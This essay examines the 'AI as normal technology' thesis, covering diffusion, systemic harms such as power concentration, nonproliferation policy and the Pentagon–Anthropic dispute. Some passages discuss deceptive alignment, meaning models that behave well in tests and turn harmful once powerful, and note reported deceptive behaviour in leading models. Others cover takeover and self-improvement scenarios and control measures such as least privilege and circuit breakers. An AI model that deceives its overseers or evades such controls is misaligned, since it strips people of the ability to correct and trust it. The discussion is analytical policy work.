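# Power concentration and systemic harm in the "AI as normal technology" thesis

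## What the normal-technology thesis claims

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, proposed the view of "AI as normal technology" in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, one that changes the economy as it spreads through most of it. They expect that spread to take decades. They also expect AI's worst effects, notably inequality and concentrated power, to resemble those of earlier technologies, and they argue against basing policy on the fear of a superintelligence, a machine so far beyond human abilities that people could no longer control it.

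Narayanan is a professor and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy; Kapoor is a doctoral candidate. Their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), criticised dubious and harmful AI products, which may help explain why readers often think they are sceptical of all AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay that set out their new view, was published on 15 April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, as part of a project on AI and democratic freedoms. By coincidence, it came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Commentators have paired the two ever since. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, says that the *AI 2027* side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan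 and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year growth like that from earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool, and say that picturing it as a humanlike intelligence does little to explain its effects on society. Their prediction covers the foreseeable future and concerns what they regard as the median outcome, though they attach no probabilities to it. Their prescription is that people can and should stay in control of AI, which they say requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Mixing prediction with prescription makes the thesis hard to test. If firms start handing important decisions to unreliable systems, the prediction is wrong, but the prescription looks more urgent.

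The word "normal" has caused some trouble. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they doubted it would convey their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to history. They do not mean that AI is minor or that its effects on society are predictable. Cars and social media had effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. Most observers were also surprised by the popularity of AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots have fed in some users.

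### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow change on a sequence of stages adapted from academic research on how innovations spread. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan traced computer programming through all of these stages.

The first stage is invention, the development of new methods. For programming, the invention is the large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text and code. The second stage is innovation, in which a company builds the model into a product, such as an editor that writes code on request. The third is adoption, in which individuals start using the editor to make simple apps. The last is adaptation, in which organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. Narayanan's example is that programming might move to "extreme personalization", presumably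 software made to fit a single user or firm, which would require a software industry rather different from today's. Adoption and adaptation together make up diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use.

Something slows the process at every stage. Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as most of the field neglected neural networks for decades. Products have reliability problems that benchmark scores tend to hide. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) gave the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) with an accuracy of 70%. An agent could get that score by succeeding every time on the same 70% of tasks, or by failing at random three times in ten, whatever the task. A firm could give the first agent the tasks it always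 completes and keep the rest for people, but it could hardly leave the second unattended. Narayanan's team measured models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

Adoption depends on how fast people learn what a tool is good for and where it is risky, and adaptation depends on how fast institutions move. Programmers took up coding agents unusually quickly, but software engineering shows that much can still be left to change after a fast start. Narayanan divides an engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product for which somebody is accountable. Coding agents shorten the second part, which he puts at perhaps a third of the job. On that estimate, if coding took no time and the other two parts stayed the same,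 an engineer's output would rise by half. A tenfold gain would require changes in the parts that involve customers, testing and responsibility, which Narayanan thinks are, if anything, growing.

### Why the authors expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical evidence is electrification. They cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from simply bringing electricity into their existing plants. The large gains came once they had redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which meant new buildings, new ways of controlling the work, more autonomy for workers, and different hiring and training. Firms could not have designed all this in advance, so they worked it out by experiment, industry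 by industry.

"AI as Normal Technology" also describes a feedback loop between using AI and improving it. Developers improve a product by observing it in real use, and where mistakes have serious consequences they can widen that use only gradually. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within a few hours. Self-driving cars went through a broadly similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because they could not safely practise at that rate on public roads. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, and firms hesitate to share sensitive data with AI companies, so each sector may have to go through the loop separately.

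Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on economic grounds against the idea that one sufficiently general system could automate most jobs at once. They argue that once a machine can do a task cheaply, the value of that task falls and people move to work that machines cannot yet do, some of which does not exist today. By the time firms had put to use a system that could perform every economically valuable task of 2025, the set of valuable tasks would therefore have changed.

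The thesis is compatible with continued improvement in AI, a point readers often miss. "AI as Normal Technology" states that its argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and in their September guide Narayanan and Kapoor told these new sympathisers that they had probably misunderstood it. They wrote that a weak model is no evidence for the thesis, just as a breakthrough the next day would be no evidence against it. Even spectacular benchmark records therefore leave the forecast more or less unchanged. Fast and deep adoption in work where errors have serious consequences would count against it, and the original essay lists the rate of adoption as a key metric to track.

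In the same guide they reduced the thesis to its core. A long causal chain separates a gain in AI capability from its effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it. Individuals, firms and governments therefore have many points of leverage over the outcome, and should worry less about how fast capabilities grow. They treat this causal picture as the thesis and any specific forecast as secondary. They call it a very weak claim, close to a tautology for anyone who already thinks this way. That description is a little misleading. Hardly anyone would deny that the chain exists, but their argument also requires that it stay long and that the people with leverage along it be willing and able to use it.

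### Capability and power

The other half of the thesis concerns control. Narayanan and Kapoor split "intelligence" into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor find "intelligence" too ill-defined to support a familiar argument that AI could take over, which ranks species by intelligence, places a future AI as far above humans as humans are above other animals, and concludes that it could do what it liked with humans.

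In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, loss of control requires two steps. Rising capability has to turn into power, and the powerful system then has to act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be stopped, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop capability from becoming power, though they accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They think this is possible because a system's power depends partly on the environment in which people put it. A model that can write flawless legal contracts has no power to sign one until somebody gives it the authority. Their May 2025 follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, applies this distinction to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loosely defined goal of a system that matches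 people across most tasks. They argue that because capability and power are distinct, there is no reason to expect a point in AI development after which humanity can no longer stay in control.

The means of control that Narayanan and Kapoor propose are mostly familiar from other fields. Under the cybersecurity rule of "least privilege", a program gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker halts a system that crosses a safety threshold. Auditors inspect systems before and during use. Organisations also tend to extend trust in steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor use this to argue against the best-known thought experiment about misaligned AI, in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole them, its owners would shut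 it down and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system charge of anything important.

A more capable AI system might behave well in tests and turn harmful only after gaining power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. It treats this as an engineering problem on which developers have an advantage, because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

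"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that AI is unlikely to leave people far behind, because people will be using AI too. Chess is an exception because it depends so heavily on speed of calculation. The paper argues that for most work that matters, AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people who use AI. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

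Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, rejects both this category and the claim that control without alignment is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude one large area, military AI, from their analysis, saying that its secrecy and unusual dynamics call for separate treatment.

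The economic argument is that better models will not remove the barriers to diffusion, and the safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment. The two share a few premises, above all the rejection of superintelligence as a coherent idea, but are otherwise largely independent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader may accept either without the other, and report that the economic argument has won more agreement. A reader could, for example, expect AI to take decades to spread through hospitals and law firms and still consider takeover a serious danger, or expect rapid diffusion and think AI controllable.

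### If AI comes to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, is the development most likely to undermine the thesis. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come before most institutions were ready. It reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor have examined the less routine parts of research. In an August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, the index to their newsletter, they reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

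Their claims about the effects of self-improvement do not fit together perfectly. In the main text of the September 2025 guide, they say that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better technical design cannot remove them. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement should make no difference if every important limit is external, so they seem to allow in the footnote that some limits may not be. Elsewhere in the guide, they say that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

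In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and he named recursive self-improvement as the example. He takes seriously the companies racing towards it, but separates four things that people in the field often confuse: AI that improves itself, AI that resembles a human mind, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. He thinks none of these implies any of the others. "Self-improvement" might mean little more than a program that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps the ones that work, or it might mean replacing the creativity of the worldwide research community. Even the second kind would not cure cancer by itself, since a new treatment must go through clinical trials, which often take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

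He went further on the economy, arguing that AI capable of transforming it is in one sense already here. Even if models stopped improving, the transformation would happen gradually over a couple of decades, as firms connect AI to their existing systems, professions make their unwritten knowledge available to it, and legislators revise the rules that now keep it out. By the same reasoning, no event in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

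Narayanan did not offer this as a guarantee. He thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian whether or not those systems are aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He also thinks preventing it will take policy and politics.

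## What the thesis counts as systemic harm, and why it ranks it first

The part of "AI as Normal Technology" on risk covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and then large-scale harms that no single AI system causes. Narayanan and Kapoor list eleven of these systemic harms in one sentence, without ranking them or estimating how likely or large each one is. They claim that if AI is a normal technology, these harms as a group matter far more than the catastrophic risks.

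Four of the eleven are mainly economic: entrenched bias and discrimination (which affect who gets a job, a loan or a benefit), massive job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, and rising inequality. Four more are political: concentrated power, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. The last three concern information: a loss of social trust, a polluted information supply and the decline of the free press. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their concern with what Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe, but they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They say their worry is "simply about the current path of capitalism".

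The political items are easy to confuse. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025), a taxonomy of democratic risks, separates the use of AI to censor or coerce people from both the concentration of data, infrastructure and decisions in a few companies and governments and the gradual erosion of democracy in states that remain formally democratic. For example, a handful of AI companies could have enormous influence over a country's laws even if its government doesn't use AI to censor or coerce anyone.

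### How one harm feeds another

The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, describes a route from economic to political harm. Spending on AI is crowding out investment in almost every other sector, especially housing construction and manufacturing. Data centres use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people, so the shift lowers the overall demand for labour. Krugman expects wages to grow more slowly and thinks they could fall in real terms, though he doesn't expect mass unemployment. Workers' share of national income, which was already falling before the AI boom, then falls faster. The result is more inequality and, "potentially", social unrest and challenges to democracy, although the link from inequality to these political harms is the least tightly argued part of the account.

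*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that even if jobs change more slowly than some people predict, concentrated power could still disrupt social ties and democratic processes. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, gave an example in which the three largest private AI companies gain power by holding a critical mass of data. In this scenario, they sell the data to the government, which uses it for surveillance. Each step could be an ordinary sale or contract.

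Inequality can also determine who gets watched. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) considers a society in which AI agents act for citizens and for public bodies. Wealthier or more skilled people can keep their agents separate from the rest of their data, but people who depend on food stamps or housing aid can't, because the programmes tie them to administrative networks that record their behaviour. If the agents then converge on classifying someone as high-risk, that person loses resources and opportunities, and becomes more dependent on the programmes that record them.

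AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a long-running Stanford study of AI, describes a real case of bias in which Amazon dropped a recruiting tool in 2018 because its historical training data had made it systematically biased against women. A firm that kept such a tool would hire fewer women, which would make its next set of training data even more lopsided.

The informational harms could work in a similar way. An AI product that answers questions using newspapers' articles can take their readers and revenue, leaving fewer reporters to expose corrupt officials. However, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that one widely predicted harm of this kind, AI manipulation of elections, had not materialised.

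The list omits environmental damage. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, treats concentrated power as one cause of those risks, partly because decision-makers are insulated from the damage. By that reasoning, environmental harm belongs with the other systemic harms.

"Systemic risk" means something rather different in European law. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act ties the term to high-impact model capabilities. The code of practice under the Act specifies four systemic risks, but leaves out harm to fundamental rights, which includes large-scale discrimination. The paper calls this a significant gap. A regulator who focused on those four risks would miss much of what worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

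### The ranking argument, step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for their ranking in only a few sentences. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. People and organisations use AI to advance their own interests.
2. AI amplifies instabilities that society already has.
3. Earlier transformative technologies caused disruption of this kind.
4. AI is unlikely to escape human control.
5. Systemic harms therefore matter far more than catastrophic ones.

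Few would deny that people use AI for their own ends, but that includes people who use it to make weapons, so this point can't by itself put systemic harm above catastrophic misuse. It also locates the harm in the use of AI, consistent with the view in *AI as Normal Technology* that benefits and risks arise at deployment, but some of the harms the paper lists begin earlier. *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response* (McCullough, Newman and Nguyen, 2026) describes companies that extract data from people at work to train AI systems, especially robots. A photograph with the article shows factory workers in Tamil Nadu with cameras strapped to their heads. Any effect this has on those workers comes before anyone deploys the robot. Krugman's mechanism also starts before deployment, since investors move their money when they expect AI to pay off, whether or not any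 firm has yet used it productively.

Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, go further. They say the problems lie in the systems, the companies behind them and the governments increasingly in thrall to those companies, and that their criticism has nothing to do with users' personal ethics. Narayanan and Kapoor could extend their premise to cover people who build and finance AI and still rank systemic harm first, but they would find it harder to keep their advice to concentrate on deployment.

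Self-interest may also affect which harms companies talk about. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that no company in its sample acknowledged the risk of concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits. Several, including JPMorgan Chase and IBM, acknowledged that AI might displace workers. This silence about power is weak evidence of what executives believe, but companies use annual reports to warn investors about threats to the company, and gaining power is seldom such a threat.

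#### Does "amplifier" explain anything?

The essay treats AI as an amplifier of existing instabilities, but it does not specify how much AI would amplify them or what would limit the effect. Both are needed to predict how severe the harm would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not on its own establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. It adds that one must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Narayanan and Kapoor claim less than catastrophe, but their argument also requires both explanations.

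Krugman explains how amplification works for inequality, and the Amazon case shows how it works for bias. The two mechanisms have little in common, since one works through investment and the other through training data. "Amplifier" names a family of such mechanisms without explaining any of them. The term also covers benefits. In his Seoul keynote, Narayanan said that AI would greatly amplify human potential, much as a crane multiplies its operator's strength. Because the term fits both a more skilled worker and a stronger dictator, it doesn't help predict which of them a society will get.

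Researchers could test this claim. If AI only amplifies existing problems, the same systems should do the most damage where inequality is already high or courts are already weak, and fairly little elsewhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI does more than amplify. It says that AI, unlike earlier technologies, gives its owners advantages in data and computing power that compound over time and eliminate competitors. If so, AI could produce a monopoly in a previously healthy market with hardly any instability to amplify. The contrast with earlier technologies seems overstated, since railways and telephone networks also favoured companies that were already large. But the paper does identify a mechanism, compounding, that would make the harm worse than the word "amplifier" suggests.

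#### What the precedents support

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality. Socialism and Marxism arose in response. They also cite *Power and Progress*, a history of technology and prosperity by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

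All this makes it likely that AI will cause serious disruption, but it gives much less reason to expect any particular item on the list, which is best read as a set of possibilities. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the social effects of AI three to five years ahead were "anyone's guess", even if models stopped improving.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the precedent is big enough. Its argument is that people could turn to mental work when machines replaced muscle, but it is unclear what they will turn to when machines do mental work as well. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it gives little reason to change the ranking, because if it is right, the economic harms will be larger than history suggests.

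#### Takeover and misuse

The ranking depends most on the claim that people will keep control of AI. The AI Futures Project, which rejects that claim, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and so gain the abilities that Narayanan and Kapoor say it won't have. Anyone who shares that forecast has no reason to accept the ranking.

Even a small chance of catastrophe could overturn this ranking. Suppose the systemic harms are certain and a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad. If importance is likelihood multiplied by severity, the systemic harms come first only when the chance of catastrophe is below one in a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for the likelihood or severity of either. They would probably reply that nobody should base policy on invented numbers, which is reasonable, but calling the systemic harms "far more important" still compares likelihood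 and severity, just without numbers.

Misuse is a harder problem for the ranking than takeover, because an attack with AI doesn't require anyone to lose control of it. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply to him, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that slow diffusion supports only their argument about jobs. Their argument about misuse depends on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption.

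"AI as Normal Technology" gives some evidence that defenders can keep up. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and although anyone could download them, they became mainly defensive tools. For biological attacks, the paper points out that someone with the right information still needs materials, specialised equipment and the unwritten know-how to use them. But a large part of an experienced laboratory worker's know-how is troubleshooting, and a report from Harvard's Belfer Center gives some reason to doubt that a lack of it will remain an obstacle. The report considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk where AI meets biology, because language models and open-source biological tools can help people reason through protocols and troubleshoot their work.

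Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a smooth transition. They say AI-assisted cyberattacks will put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they call governments' record on building resilience "underwhelming". For misuse, then, the ranking holds only if governments build defences that they have mostly not built. Until they do, it seems more accurate to rank catastrophic misuse alongside the systemic harms than below them. The two are also connected, because a government weakened by backsliding and public distrust would be worse at protecting hospitals or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor have little reason to resist this change, since they have repudiated their earlier view that worrying about superintelligence distracts from more immediate harms.

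### A clinic with one doctor

The harms at the top of the ranking can occur even when AI works perfectly. Bruce Schneier, who writes on security and technology, and Nathan Sanders give an example in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026). They imagine an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could use that time to listen to patients and explain things more fully. Or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four other doctors.

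Suppose the assistant is accurate and does exactly what the practice wants, and that each of the five doctors used to see 20 patients in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. The remaining doctor sees all 100, for just under five minutes each. The practice treats as many people as before, but four doctors have lost their jobs, the fifth has a much harder job, and the patients get less of a doctor's attention. The owners save four salaries unless competition forces them to cut their fees.

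Schneier and Sanders attribute the harm to market incentives and say that technology does not decide which way the practice goes. They are largely right, since a practice owned by its doctors might buy the same software and choose longer appointments. But the managers presumably wanted to cut costs before the assistant arrived, and could not, because no doctor could get through 100 patients in a day. The harm required both the incentive and a tool for acting on it. "Amplifier" is a poor description of the assistant, which mainly removed a limit that had protected doctors and patients from the managers' incentives, rather than adding to existing overwork. Surveillance may well follow the same pattern, since the cost of human watchers used to limit how many people a state could follow.

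Alignment would not help either, because the assistant is already aligned with the people who pay for it. Making it serve the doctors or the patients instead would mean settling a dispute over who should run the clinic. Rachel Thomas made a similar point about policing in *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power* (2023), under the heading "Harmful if it doesn’t work; Harmful if it works". Police in several American cities had used facial recognition to identify Black people protesting against police racism and killings. A false match can get the wrong person arrested, and even a correct match threatens the right to protest.

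One clinic letting four doctors go is not a systemic harm. The doctors might find other work, and cheaper appointments might bring in people who had gone without a doctor. Narayanan often cites radiologists, whose numbers have grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would be practically extinct in five years. He attributes this partly to the extra demand created when a task becomes faster and cheaper. Whether the clinic's choice becomes part of a systemic harm depends on whether demand grows quickly enough and how many other clinics do the same. Competition pushes them to do so, since a clinic that keeps all five doctors has higher costs than rivals that don't.

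The example also creates a difficulty for the claim that people will stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their work supervising AI, as the remaining doctor does here. With under five minutes per patient, that doctor can hardly check the assistant's recommendations and will probably approve most of them. The pursuit of self-interest, from which the ranking argument starts, can therefore erode the human control that the argument later relies on.

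### Does "normal" make the harms acceptable?

Some critics object to the word "normal" itself. Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a 23 November talk on AI in education, asks what changed between Narayanan and Kapoor's book, which called much of AI snake oil, and their essay, which calls AI normal. She doesn't believe that AI now works as advertised, and suggests that people may have got used to fraud and deception by the powerful in and around Silicon Valley. She also thinks that placing AI in a long line of ordinary technologies supports a story of "progress" in which technology moves inevitably in one direction. She counters that story with the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production*, which traces how corporate and military interests shaped automation in post-war America. Watters allows that her reading may be ungenerous, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose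 the word to counter hype about superintelligence.

The objection mostly misreads the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism. They use "normal" to mean what usually happens, which can be bad, and have explained that they do not mean minor. Thompson summarizes their position as saying that it is normal for a new technology to create bubbles, winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies. Narayanan and Kapoor rank such harms above catastrophe, so it would be odd to accuse them of taking the harms lightly.

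Watters has a better case about how the word "normal" sounds. An artist and creative writer who commented on the AI as Normal Technology newsletter was "taken by the idea of 'normal' (thus accepted) technology". This commenter liked the idea, but read "normal" in the way Watters fears. One comment can't show how common that reading is.

Her point about power is harder to answer. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan as saying that the environment in which people deploy AI "is something that we control". In the clinic, managers control it, and the dismissed doctors and the patients have no say. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power as one of eleven harms. In Noble's account of automation, those who already hold power also decide what gets built and whom it serves, so they contribute to most of the other ten.

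## Power concentrated by restrictions on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued about safety policy more than any other way AI might concentrate power. Some people who fear catastrophe want to limit who may build, release or use the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They think it would leave AI to a few companies, give governments lasting power over those companies, and still fail to contain dangerous capabilities for long.

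### From licences to a breaking dam

In their May 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government that wants to contain a dangerous capability has to control every way of getting it. Restricting the leading companies is not enough, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan infer that effective enforcement would mean restricting open-weight models, and even paid access to capable models that companies run on their own servers. It would also require licences and give officials continuing authority over which models a company may release.

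Licences would also reduce competition, since some developers could not afford to comply and others could not get approval. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that less competition would make society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The government would also gain leverage over the remaining companies, because officials could ask for other things in return for granting a licence.

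Finally, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, and that one breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could get around it. A society that had trusted the restriction would have prepared less for attacks, so it would suffer more when the restriction failed.

The argument says that capable models would leak out despite restrictions, but also that restrictions would let a few companies monopolise them. These claims seem to conflict, but both could hold, because the restrictions would presumably bind only people who obey the law. A start-up or a university would give up its open-weight model, while a criminal group would keep its copy.

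The claim that restrictions crowd out preparation is weaker. Kapoor and Narayanan explain why politicians might prefer restrictions. A president can impose them alone, for instance under the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive wide powers over private industry, and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. But they also say the US government has neglected resilience even without a nonproliferation regime, so rejecting restrictions would not by itself make anyone prepare.

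### What makes an intervention "extraordinary"

Thompson wrote that treating AI as abnormal would compel the government to stop companies from selling products it considered too dangerous, and called such rules "extraordinary". Kapoor and Narayanan found this vague and offered a definition with three criteria.

An extraordinary intervention tends to have three features. It is precautionary, restricting people because of an anticipated harm rather than one that has happened. It burdens parties who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a company loses sales because a criminal might misuse its product. And it bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations or executive orders. A measure can be extraordinary without having all three features, but the more it has, the stronger its justification needs to be. It also needs a stronger justification if a less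 restrictive alternative would work.

This leaves room for many policies. Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary testing before a model's release low on the scale, because it could give defenders time to prepare. They call export controls on chips modest, since countries routinely restrict sensitive exports, though they doubt that the controls do much to stop dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. They accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They object mainly to authority with no stated limit. They ask whether people who favour extraordinary measures would also support requiring approval for every new model, or restricting the movement of AI researchers between countries. If there is no answer, they expect demands for government power to escalate as models improve.

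That is a fair challenge, but the three marks are an odd way to measure concentrated power. Drug approval is precautionary and imposes costs on manufacturers before anyone has been hurt, yet most people regard it as ordinary government. None of the marks concerns how many companies would survive a rule or when the officials' authority would expire, so Congress could pass a law in the normal way, after a real disaster, and still create a monopoly.

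### Uranium, encryption and bomb recipes

Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show what serious nonproliferation requires. It has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The effort was somewhat enforceable because it is hard to make a bomb without enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI, since the core techniques are public and a rival state can match the leading models within months. They add that governments built the nuclear regime once, but AI will not be the last digital technology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. If each one justified new controls, government power over what people may build and publish would permanently expand.

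Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, and export controls would make no sense if chips didn't matter. But the comparison mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because better methods let developers reach a given capability with less computing power, while no software can remove a bomb's need for fissile material.

Their domestic precedents are more mixed. The US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It imposed export controls, proposed compulsory "backdoors" that would let officials read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose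 first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. In their opposite example, terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance.

These cases show that governments overreach when a technology frightens them. They are weaker evidence for a slippery slope, because the political system pulled back in two of the three. Encryption is also an unusually favourable comparison for opponents of restriction. It mainly protects individuals from states and companies, while AI can also help states and companies watch individuals, so leaving AI unrestricted would not necessarily spread power in the same way.

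### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a licensing regime could soon let governments control which AI research and products people may share publicly. They cite the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk as a sign of such control.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling, traces the dispute to Anthropic's contracts. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined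 that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, compares the results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, based on an "empty invocation of national security". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

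The appeals case depended on the meaning of a few verbs in the 2018 law, which defines a supply-chain risk through acts such as sabotaging a system, extracting its data or otherwise manipulating it. Anthropic said that Congress was targeting hostile states and other bad actors. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, rejected that reading. He reasoned that to "manipulate" a system could simply mean to control it skilfully, so Anthropic's conduct mattered regardless of its motives. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

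Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and said that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September decision still stood when that article appeared on 20 November.

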